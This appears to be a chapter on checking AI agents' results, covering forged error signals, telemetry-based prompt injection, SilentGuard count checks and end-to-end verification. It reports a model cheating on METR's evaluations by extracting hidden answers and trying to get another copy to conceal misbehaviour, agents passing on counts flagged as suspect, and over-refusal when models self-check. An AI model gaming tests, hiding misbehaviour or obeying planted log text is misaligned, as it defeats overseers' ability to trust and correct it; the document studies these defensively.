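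The 70% figure is easy to misread because the study left out every fault that the tests had caught. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults and its tests catch 900 before release. If a person finds 70 of the remaining 100 and monitors find 30, the person has found 70% of the silent failures but only 7% of all faults. Wu's figure therefore can't show that reading the output is better than testing, only that extensive tests can leave important failures for a person to find. Wu also points out that the operator may have been unusually attentive.

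A much larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), has less of this problem because it isn't limited to failures that the monitors missed. It examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Generative AI services also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

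Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in human reports to the fact that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the services' monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of services. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. A fluent wrong answer doesn't count as a failed call, so users often have to report such errors themselves. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve on average, partly because engineers often had to pass human reports to another team. The data are more than two years old, so Microsoft's monitoring may have improved since then.

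Selection also affects Wu's duration figures, because a failure that was still undetected when the study ended could have lasted much longer than the 60-day backup incident. Wu estimates that finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

Wu also checked whether the assistant's daily audit could have prevented the first 15 incidents. It would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. By Wu's own scoring, the checks added after each incident would at least half block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. The list also has a selection effect, since it leaves out any incidents the audit prevented, so fully catching none of these 15 doesn't mean that the audit never prevented anything.

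The improvement from zero to 13 is also unsurprising, because Wu already knew about the incidents when writing the new checks. Fixing a single fault didn't prevent similar ones. For example, an automated tool inserted a faulty line into eight scripts two days after Wu had fixed the same mistake in another script. Wu found no recurrences of a mistake once all the code was automatically scanned for it.

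Wu deliberately introduced 16 faults to look for unknown weaknesses. Ten repeated known incidents, and six tested suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added new checks in response to the blind-spot tests, so the final result is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of fault.

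## How are error and success signals forged?

Anyone who can write to the channel that carries a signal can forge it, and so can a faulty program. Internet engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Attackers can fake one of the internet's basic error messages, and administrators who block that type of message to stop the fakes also lose the real ones.

### An error message without a sender's proof

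Data crosses the internet in packets, and each link has a maximum packet size. *Path MTU Discovery* (Mogul and Deering, 1990) specifies how a sender can find the largest size that fits through every link. The sender starts with the largest packets its first link accepts and marks them "don't fragment", so routers may not split them. If a packet is too large for the next link, the router discards it and returns an error message with that link's size limit. The sender then switches to smaller packets.

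Nothing in an ICMP error message proves that a router sent it. Gont (2010) explains in *ICMP Attacks against TCP* that an attacker can forge one without seeing any of the TCP connection's traffic. The attacker has to know or guess the addresses and port numbers that identify the connection, which is sometimes feasible.

A report can give a packet size limit as low as 68 bytes in IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system. If each packet needs 40 bytes for its headers, a 1,500-byte packet carries 1,460 bytes of data and a 68-byte packet carries 28. The sender therefore needs 1,460 / 28 ≈ 52 times as many packets to send the same data. If the headers take up more than 68 bytes, no data fits.

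Mogul and Deering anticipated false reports of a larger packet size limit, and they forbade senders to increase their packet size in response to any report of a larger limit. But a sender has to act on reports of a smaller limit, because it can't tell false ones from real ones.

Signatures don't easily prevent forged error messages. The error message quotes only the beginning of the discarded packet, so even if both computers sign their traffic, the sender can't recompute the signature from the quoted part. Routers could sign the error messages, but every sender would then need a way to verify every router on the path, which Gont considers infeasible.

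### Blocked reports and hanging connections

Administrators can stop the forgeries by blocking ICMP, the protocol that carries these error messages, but this also blocks the real reports. *TCP Problems with Path MTU Discovery* (Lahey, 2000) describes the result, which engineers call a black hole. Small packets still get through, so the connection opens normally and a ping, a small test packet, succeeds. The first large packet is lost, and the sender keeps resending it at the same size. In one recorded example, a computer sent the same 1,460 bytes 13 times in about eight minutes and gave up a minute later.

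Router bugs cause some black holes, but Lahey says that administrators who block all ICMP messages are often responsible. In *Over-Zealous Security Administrators Are Breaking the Internet*, van den Berg and Dibowitz describe a home user whose connection accepts packets of up to 1,492 bytes, while the networks on either side accept 1,500. A company's web server would only have to shorten its packets by eight bytes, but it can't adjust if the company's firewall discards the ICMP message reporting that they are too large.

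Acting on every error report lets attackers slow a connection down, but ignoring every report can make the connection hang. According to Gont, the standard for IPsec, a system for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, requires the software to let local administrators choose how to handle these reports.

### Testing a report against what gets through

A sender has other evidence about packet size, because the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives. Two operating systems, OpenBSD and NetBSD, have used this evidence since 2005. Gont describes the procedure:

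1. The sender ignores a report unless it quotes data that is still waiting for an acknowledgment.
2. It discards a report that claims a limit larger than any packet it has sent.
3. If no packet larger than the claimed limit has arrived so far, it believes the report at once.
4. If larger packets have already arrived, it records the report and waits. It acts on the report only if the data times out, and it drops the report if the receiver acknowledges the data.

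Suppose 1,500-byte packets have been arriving when an attacker forges a report that the limit is 68 bytes. The sender learns that the report is false from the next acknowledgment. If the limit really has fallen to 1,492 bytes, the data times out once before the sender adjusts, so genuine reports take effect a little later. An attacker can still succeed early in a connection, when step 3 applies. The sender could prevent this by always waiting, but many connections would then start more slowly.

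Senders can also find a workable packet size without the routers' reports. *Packetization Layer Path MTU Discovery* (Mathis and Heffner, 2007) describes a method in which the sender occasionally tries a larger packet. If the receiver acknowledges it, the sender adopts the new size. If only the test packet is lost, the sender treats that size as too large. If other packets are also lost, the test is inconclusive, because the network may be congested. Each clear result narrows the range of possible sizes until further searching isn't worth the effort.

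With this method, a sender can ignore all ICMP messages, so forging or blocking them has no effect. An attacker would instead have to identify the test packets and block them, which usually requires far more control over the network. However, the search takes time, and each protocol that divides data into packets needs its own version of the method. *Packetization Layer Path MTU Discovery for Datagram Transports* (Fairhurst, Jones and colleagues) later extended it to protocols such as UDP, which sends separate messages without TCP's built-in acknowledgments.

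A workaround can also hide the original fault. Lahey warned that if senders detected black holes and switched to smaller packets, people might not notice the misconfigured firewalls, and connections would remain slower than necessary. Lahey therefore recommended that senders log each black hole they detect.

### Logs that outsiders help to write

In an AI system, tool output, logs and alerts all reach the model as text. A false claim in that text can affect anything the model does with its tools, whereas a forged size report can change only one number.

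This matters most for agents that operate computer systems. They diagnose and repair faults using telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and alerts that a system records about its own operation. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders write part of this material. For example, a storage service's log contains exact copies of the file names, search terms and software names that visitors send. The log accurately records what they sent, but that text may contain a false claim.

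An attacker can write a misleading claim into a log, where a language model will read it alongside the system's own reports. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places misleading text or instructions in material that a model will later read. Decoys, which are fake files or services that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the risk because an intruder can write to them and expect the defender's software to read the text.

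Pasquini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), specially written requests planted misleading telemetry, which led agents to compromise the computer clusters they were managing. The logging system recorded the requests as part of its normal operation, so the attacker didn't have to break into it.

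In the same research, a defense blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal tasks. It removes suspect content from telemetry according to the structure of each record. Such a filter can keep fields that the system fills in itself, such as the time and status code, and remove or replace fields copied from a visitor's request. This is more reliable than searching the whole log for suspicious phrases, because it doesn't depend on predicting what an attacker might write.

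But some investigations need the visitor's text, for example to identify which malformed file name crashed a program. An attacker can also produce misleading telemetry without any false text, by sending requests that cause real errors. The status codes would be correct, but an agent might still blame the wrong component. The good test result therefore applies to planted text and doesn't mean that telemetry is safe to act on.

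### False ratings for tools

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker manipulates counts instead of text. A coding agent recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked. The attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, so the agent begins to recommend the malicious library to other users.

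Suppose the secure library has 1,000 honest reports from 100 customers, 99% of them successes. If one customer adds 500 false failure reports, the success rate falls to 990 / 1,500 = 66%. If each customer counts equally, the rate falls only to about 98%, assuming the honest customers' success rates average 99%. An attacker can get around equal weighting by opening many accounts.

The paper recommends looking for concentrations of bad results, such as one account supplying 90% of the bad results for a tool. It also recommends comparing the events that customers' software sent with the events the analysis program received, and checking for unauthorized changes to the definition of success. If someone redefines a 404 error as a success, the success rate will be false even if every event is real.

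### When a working tool claims to have failed

An outside service controls the text of its own error messages, so a dishonest service or a compromised wrapper can report a failure that didn't happen. After a false timeout, the bookkeeper's assistant might send Halden Marine a second invoice. The assistant might also switch to a less reliable tool after a false message that the usual one is permanently unavailable.

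Earlier experiments used artificial errors, so they give indirect evidence about how models would react to forged ones. Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a timeout message when nothing had timed out, and the model almost always reported the failure as real. That is the right response to an accurate message, and the model had no evidence that this one was false. Zhu and colleagues rewarded agents for switching tools after a permanent error, which is also what someone forging that error might want. Neither study used messages designed to deceive, so we can't tell from their results how often an attacker would succeed.

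Error messages that tell an agent how to recover are helpful, but they also give a forger some influence over the agent's next step. The harness can reduce this risk by accepting only an error category from an outside service and supplying its own recovery instructions for that category. It can also check independently whether an action took place. After a timeout, for example, it can look up the invoice in the invoicing system before sending another.

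### A real alert in the wrong place

A model can also mix up text from different sources when there is no attacker. Wu's assistant, for example, answered an unrelated question with advice about an old alert in its chat history. A monitoring program had sent the alert, and the model treated it as a "system alert follow-up task", although nobody had given it such a task.

The alert was genuine, but the model misread it, and its mistake resembles what an attacker tries to cause. The chat history no longer distinguished the monitoring program's message from a user's request. It even attributed the alert to the assistant, which made the alert look like part of a task already under way.

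Wu's software can remove alerts from the chat history because every program that produces an alert now marks it as one. Origin labels on other material, such as articles and notes, rate each source's credibility on a five-level scale. Wu treats the prompt's instructions against fabrication as the last layer of defense because a model may not follow them.

Such labels work against an attacker only if the harness assigns them according to where it obtained the text. If it accepted a label written inside the text, anyone could claim to be the monitoring program. Labels also have to survive processing, so when a model summarizes a log that contains outsiders' text, the summary should keep the label of its least trusted source. Otherwise, an outsider's claim could later be mistaken for the assistant's own conclusion.

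A model can still ignore a correct label, so the harness should use the labels too. For example, it could refuse to change access rights if the only request to do so came from a log. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model interprets the label, but it blocks some useful repairs until a person approves them.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also forge a success signal by getting a passing score without doing the work. This differs from the false claims that Advani measured, because the scoring program itself reports success.

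METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden test set. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness.

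METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. METR expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
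| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the evaluator discards the six attempts. The 75% figure rests on only four tasks, and those may be the ones on which cheating was difficult. In METR's data, discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no results.

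METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the assigned work. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR relied instead on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

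The detected cheating rate is how often a model cheats multiplied by how often the evaluator catches it, so the rate can fall even if models cheat just as often. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs and the evaluator catches half of those, the detected rate is 5%. A later model with a detected rate of 2% might cheat in only 4% of its runs and be caught half the time, or it might still cheat in 10% and be caught a fifth of the time.

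METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. But those incidents included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior. If a future model appears to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

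Evaluators can make cheating harder by keeping the tests and expected answers on a separate machine where the agent's code can't run. This protects the scoring program from direct tampering, but the agent can still pass with a bad solution if the tests accept it.

### What an authenticated log can prove

Engineers can protect a log against later changes with an authentication code. A program calculates this short tag from a record and a secret key, and nobody without the key can feasibly produce a valid tag for a different record. HMAC, a widely used method, builds the tag with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. To protect the order of the records as well, the program includes the previous tag in each new one:

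*t*ᵢ = HMACₖ(*i*, *m*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *k* is the secret key, *i* is the record's number, *m*ᵢ is its content and *t*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's tag. The starting value *t*₀ should be unique to each run, so that nobody can replace a run's log with one from an earlier run.

Suppose the log for the bookkeeper's question contains three records. Page one arrived, page two timed out, and the assistant sent an answer. Someone without the key wants to hide the timeout. A checker that has the key recalculates the tags and gets these results:

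| Change to the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Edit record 2 to say that page two arrived | The tag of record 2 no longer matches |
| Delete record 2 and keep record 3 | The numbering has a gap, and record 3's tag depends on the missing tag |
| Swap records 2 and 3 | The numbers and tags no longer match |
| Insert an invented record | The new record has no valid tag |
| Delete records 2 and 3 | Record 1 is still valid, so the check finds nothing wrong |

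Deleting records from the end of a log can go undetected because the shortened log looks the same as one that stopped earlier. To detect the deletion, the checker needs an independent reason to expect more records, such as a heartbeat logged at fixed intervals.

When a program authenticates log records with a secret key it shares with the checker, anyone with the key, including the checker, can forge valid records. A digital signature avoids this by using one key to sign and another to verify. With either method, an attacker who takes over the machine that writes the log can forge valid records from then on. To protect older records, the program can derive a new key after each one and erase the old key, so that an attacker who steals the current key can't work backward to the earlier ones.

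Long runs produce so much text that storing every record in full is expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content. The chain can then authenticate a document's hash, which will reveal any later change to the document if someone keeps a copy to compare. The paper also describes a system that diagnosed a fault in four logged stages. The logs made it possible to find the stage that had gone wrong and restart from there with a correction.

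Authenticated messages are easier to introduce in an AI system than on the open internet. One company often runs both the harness and the wrappers, so it can give them keys without coordinating with the operator of every router on a path. Authenticating messages from outside services is harder because each supplier has to cooperate.

Even a perfect authentication code shows only that someone with the key produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. If the wrapper writes "complete: true" into every reply, each false reply gets a valid tag. So does a log that accurately records an intruder's text, or a score that an agent obtained by cheating. The bookkeeper could verify every tag in the chain and still read "€9,400", because verifying the tags doesn't check that figure against the ledger.

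## What can an end-to-end check catch that layer checks miss?

Comparing €9,400 with the ledger would reveal the mistake whichever layer had caused it, because the comparison uses only the final figure and the ledger. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the classic argument for this kind of check. The paper is about computer networks, and its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another.

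### Five ways to damage a file

The program on computer A reads the file from disk and hands it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to computer B, where another part of the program puts the file back together and writes it to disk. Saltzer and colleagues list five threats, and a perfectly reliable network would remove only one of them:

| Threat | Would a perfect network remove it? |
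|---|---|
| The disk at A returns wrong data | No |
| Software on either computer makes a mistake while copying the data | No |
| The processor or memory of either computer makes a brief error | No |
| The network loses, changes or duplicates packets | Yes |
| One of the computers crashes partway through | No |

Reinforcing every step of a file transfer with duplicate copies, timeouts and retries wouldn't rule out software errors. That would require every program involved to be error-free, and whoever writes the file transfer program doesn't write all the others. Doing everything three times would also be wasteful if faults are rare.

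Saltzer and colleagues prefer a single check at the end. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the new copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two numbers match. Otherwise, it can start again. This catches damage from all five threats and from causes nobody thought to list. The program needs this check even if the network is perfect. With it, a worse network causes more retries but doesn't make the final copy less correct.

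B reads the file back from disk because a checksum calculated from the data in its memory would miss any mistake made while writing the file.

Programmers at MIT learned that checks on each network hop can miss errors inside a gateway, a computer that passes data between local networks. Their network used a checksum on each hop from one gateway to the next, so they assumed it was reliable. But nothing protected the data while a gateway held it in memory. One gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data internally. The checksum on the next hop covered the data after the swap, so it matched. The source files of an operating system passed through this gateway many times, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

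Checks at lower layers are still useful for speed. If a network loses one packet in 100, a 100-packet file arrives complete in 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of attempts. For a 1,000-packet file, the figure is about one attempt in 23,000, so a program that relied only on the final check would almost never finish. Similarly, if each of the 50 steps in an agent's task has a 2% chance of going wrong, the agent gets through all of them only 36% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat reliability in the lower layers as a matter of performance, which means it has to keep retries rare but doesn't have to be perfect.

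The file transfer is an easy case because there is an original to compare the copy with and starting again does no harm. An AI agent often has no original to compare its work with, and if its task includes sending an invoice, starting again may send a second one.

### Checking a count without knowing the answer

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a system that runs in the harness and looks for replies that have a success status and the right format but don't answer the request. It has no original to compare a reply against, so it sends related requests to the same service and checks whether the replies are consistent.

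Suppose the bookkeeper asks how many of Halden Marine's 120 invoices are unpaid. The agent sends a query for invoices with the status "unpaid". The harness then sends two more queries of its own, one for invoices whose status is not "unpaid" and one for all the customer's invoices. Every invoice belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so

matches with the condition + matches with its negation = matches without the condition.

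| What the database does | Unpaid | Not unpaid | All | Do the first two add up to the third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the filter correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | Yes, 30 + 90 = 120 |
| Ignores the filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No, 120 + 120 = 240 |
| Never reports more than 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No, 20 + 20 = 40 |

If a query has several conditions, SilentGuard tests each one separately while keeping the others in place, which takes two extra queries per condition. When the numbers don't add up, it repeats the request once. If the second result also fails, SilentGuard removes the count from the reply and notifies the agent that the number couldn't be verified. It then accepts only a count from a query that passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

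SilentGuard's developers also sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with the success code 200. ChEMBL, a database of molecules used in drug research, returned 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three services silently dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. Of the 14 services that the developers could test with an oversized page request, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault. The survey doesn't show how often agents send such requests, but an agent that sends one can't rely on getting an error message.

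### Agents that report a number they know is suspect

In the main experiment, agents had to count the records in a simulated catalog of 400 that matched two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records, and each fault persisted however often they asked. The developers tested six kinds of fault, such as dropping the last condition or treating "and" as "or". The table gives averages for seven open models:

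| What the harness does when the check fails | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

Withholding the count worked for all seven models and didn't reduce accuracy on tasks without a fault.

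A second experiment separated the evidence of a fault from the power to act on it. A language model judged whether each count was trustworthy. In half of the settings, it also saw the results of the harness's extra queries. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or made the harness block the count. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

| | Verdict is advice | Harness blocks the count |
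|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking didn't help when the judge lacked the extra queries, because a wrong count looks like a right one on its own. With the extra queries, the judge flagged most of the faulty results, but advice still didn't help, because the agent reported the flagged count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Agents did react to warnings. In the experiments with a plain warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models often noticed a conflict with a tool's result and adopted the result anyway.

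The judge was also unnecessary, because simple addition in the harness left fewer wrong answers and needed no extra model calls.

Hiding the suspect number from the agent also helps. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of these wrong answers, the agent had kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

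More capable models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of the runs with a fault when there was no check, but in no more than 1.4% with SilentGuard. A plain warning reduced Sol's error rate from 89.4%, the highest of the three, to 11.3%, so some newer models may need less enforcement. When the developers told the three models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers were wrong, but their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they started refusing to answer almost everything. Outsiders can't check these results because the runs took place at Genentech, a biotechnology company that doesn't allow the developers to release the logs.

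The 1.7% also depends on the choice of faults, since the count check can detect all six kinds. The developers later wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a model, and wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### What withholding costs

When a fault occurs, SilentGuard usually withholds the answer and rarely corrects a wrong one. In the main experiment, 95.8% of the answers under a fault were "cannot be determined". Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% because some faults don't change the count, and SilentGuard withheld those results too.

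How good a trade this is depends on how common faults are. The developers combined their results for a system in which 25% of tasks have a fault. SilentGuard then answers 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers are wrong. An agent without it answers 90%, and 24.6% of its answers are wrong. For 1,000 tasks, that gives roughly:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SilentGuard | 679 | 221 | 100 |
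| With SilentGuard | 648 | 22 | 330 |

The user loses about 30 correct answers and avoids about 200 wrong ones. For invoices, that is a good trade if someone can look up the unanswered cases. The check also takes time. A run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens. Even without a fault, the harness sent an average of 5.2 extra queries per filtered count.

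The developers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count by another route. For the original six kinds of fault, this produced correct counts in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in 3.0%. But in 216 tests with the new kinds of fault, the harness labeled 49 wrong repaired counts as verified. Users can't distinguish these forged success signals from genuine ones.

On real services, most of SilentGuard's benefit came from checking parameter names rather than from the count identity. The developers gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with the name of one filter changed. Without protection, agents gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs. With SilentGuard, 21.3% of the counts were wrong and 69.5% were correct. The name check, which rejects parameters missing from the service's published list, left 21.0% wrong on its own. Most of the remaining errors involved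 services that accept filters inside a search string, where a list of parameter names is little help. The strongest evidence for the count identity therefore comes from simulated services.

### Reading back a write

An agent that changes something can check its work by looking at the result. Saltzer and colleagues explain why an acknowledgment from the network isn't enough. The ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to programs because the receiving computer could still fail before acting on the message. The sending program needed the receiving program to confirm that it had done what the message asked. For the same reason, the designers of SWALLOW, an experimental storage system, left out delivery confirmations and had the storage program confirm that it had safely stored the data.

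A confirmation can also get lost, as when the service sends an invoice but the assistant gets a timeout. Wang (2026) points out in *Callability Is Not Operability* that the model's input is the same whether or not the action succeeded, so even a perfect model can't be sure whether to retry. Unless the service makes requests idempotent, the harness has to look up the invoice before retrying.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested the lookup. After an ambiguous reply, their tool wrapper waits briefly and then reads the current state. The check returns one of three verdicts:

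- **True:** The change is there, so the wrapper reports success.
- **False:** The change is missing, so the wrapper may retry.
- **Unknown:** The evidence is inconclusive, so the wrapper doesn't retry yet.

The third verdict is necessary because many services keep copies of their data on several machines, and a read immediately after a write can reach a copy that doesn't have the new record yet. If the wrapper treated the missing record as proof of failure, it would repeat the write and create the duplicate it was supposed to prevent. The check also has to cover every required field, not just whether the record exists, because an interrupted write can leave an invoice record without an amount.

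At the highest fault rate in the simulator, an agent that retried blindly duplicated an action in 72% of runs of a task that included sending a welcome message and in 76% of runs of a task that recorded an invoice. With the wrapper, both rates fell to 20%. Each figure comes from 25 runs with one small Gemini model. The comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys that make requests idempotent, so the gain over a sensibly designed agent would probably be smaller. In a separate test, checking without retrying worked about as well as checking and then retrying, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check.

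In Wang's experiments, the service also sometimes reported success when the change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Letting agents check the actual state reduced wrong final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points across Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the benefit varied considerably between models. Wang designed the tasks to trigger these faults, so the result shows that the check works when they occur, but not how often they occur.

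Agents don't reliably make such checks unprompted. *Soteria* (2026) describes tests with rules such as "after every write, read the same file to verify it". When the rules weren't enforced, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one in 21 of 43 tasks. In one of them, it fetched a list of experiments, wrote a results file and made no other tool calls, so it never read the file back. This count measures missing checks rather than failures, since a file can be correct even if the agent didn't verify it.

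*StateAct* (2026) extends the idea to whole tasks. When an agent declares that it has finished, a second agent receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the first agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. The second agent has to find the file or database that the instruction refers to, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the first agent created. If something is missing, the first agent gets up to three chances to correct it. Withholding the first agent's messages should avoid a weakness of the judges in Advani's study, which read the transcript and tended to accept confident closing messages.

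### Why most programs skip the final check

Most file transfer programs skip the final check that Saltzer and colleagues recommend. They rely on TCP, whose checks end in the receiving computer's network software, before the file reaches the disk. Moors explains why in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*. Reading every file back doubles the disk access at the receiving end, and the checking program can have bugs of its own. Most programs would also benefit little, because errors inside a computer are rare. Moors concludes that designers can skip the final check if they have good reason to trust every part between the previous check and the place where someone uses the result.

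By this standard, AI systems need more end-to-end checks than ordinary file transfers do. Eleven of 15 public APIs gave at least one silently wrong reply to a slightly wrong request, and agents usually pass such replies on. Even Moors's assumption about errors inside a computer looks less safe in large data centers, where about one processor in a thousand silently miscalculates. But a check still has to be worth the extra work. A wrong balance could lead to a dispute with a customer, while an awkward sentence in an internal note probably doesn't justify five extra queries.

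Moors also argues that the network has to handle some problems itself. If many computers send too much data at once, each has a reason to keep sending and hope that the others slow down, so the network has to limit the traffic. Something similar can happen when thousands of agents retry their requests to an overloaded model server. Each harness can check its own answers, but only the server's operator can see the total load and share out the capacity.

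Deciding where the "end" is also takes some care. Saltzer and colleagues compare a phone call with a recorded message. A listener on the phone can cope with a short gap by asking the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone playing back a recording can't do that, so the recording has to be accurate. Similarly, a bookkeeper who doubts a figure in the chat window can ask about it. If a program uses the same figure overnight to send payment reminders, nobody sees it first, so the harness has to check it. Moors points out that the true end is usually a person, but that designers generally don't want to leave tedious work like checking data entirely to people.

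### Wrong answers that pass the check

Every integrity check can miss some errors. As Moors notes, damaged data can match its checksum by chance. A good 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in four billion. The count identity has much larger gaps, because some errors always satisfy it.

Suppose the invoice database treats the filter "unpaid" as "begins with unpaid", so it also counts ten invoices marked "unpaid-disputed" and reports 40 unpaid invoices instead of 30. If it applies the same wrong rule to the negation, it reports 80 others, and the two counts still add up to the correct total of 120. The check passes because it tests only whether the two groups cover every invoice without overlapping, not whether each invoice is in the right group. A service that deliberately keeps its false replies consistent can also pass. SilentGuard caught only 2.8% of the answers from such a service.

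The agent can also ask the wrong question. In the SilentGuard study of 60 wrong answers that agents had given about real services, the count identity would have caught only eight. In 14 cases, the agent had left out the second condition, and in 38 it had written a query that was consistent but meant something different from the user's question. In the bookkeeper example, an agent that looked up the wrong customer would still get three numbers that add up.

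The check sometimes fails even though the service is working. If five of the 120 invoices have no status, a database may leave them out of both groups and report 30 unpaid invoices and 85 others. These add up to 115, not 120, so SilentGuard would withhold the count of 30 even though it correctly reflects the filter. The check can also fail if someone adds an invoice between two queries, because the total changes.

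*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking actions before they happen, because a test that runs afterward passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part, and people can't review every action of a fast agent. For example, an agent might tell an editing tool to "insert after line 12". If an earlier edit has moved the lines, the new text silently goes in the wrong place. If the instruction also has to quote the text around that line, the harness can compare the quotation with the file first and refuse the edit if they differ. But this approach assumes that the tool carries out approved actions faithfully, so it would miss a write that the tool lost or only partly completed, which reading back the result would catch.

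### Answers with nothing to compare

Filtered counts are unusually easy to check. SilentGuard's developers examined the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 of 84 operations allowed some exact check. All 43 search and list operations did, but only five of the 16 operations that fetch a single record by its ID did. These services are well documented, so the share of operations that allow an exact check is probably lower for internal company tools.

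When no exact rule exists, SilentGuard learns rules from earlier correct replies, such as which fields usually appear or that a price is positive. Learned rules can be wrong, so it only warns when a reply breaks one. Learned rules helped much less than exact ones. On ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, agents with SilentGuard completed 36.0% of the tasks with silent faults, and a combination of two published methods reached 32.7%. Sending every call twice did better than either, at 43.7%, because half of the faults affected only the first call. But it repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard.

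Much of what language models write cannot be checked against an exact answer. No equation can show that a news digest chose the right stories or that a letter to a late-paying customer has the right tone. Software can check parts of such a text, such as whether every amount in the letter appears in the ledger and whether every document it cites exists. But a letter can pass these checks and still leave out the one payment the customer is disputing, and someone who knows the case has to catch the omission.

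### Finding the faulty part

An end-to-end check can show that €9,400 is wrong, but not why. The fault could be in the database, the wrapper, the harness or the model server, or the ledger itself could be out of date. Moors makes the same point about networks, where a check at the end often can't identify which component to replace, while a check on each link can. Saltzer and colleagues suggest treating two failures of the same transfer as a sign that some part of the system needs repair, but the checksum doesn't identify that part.

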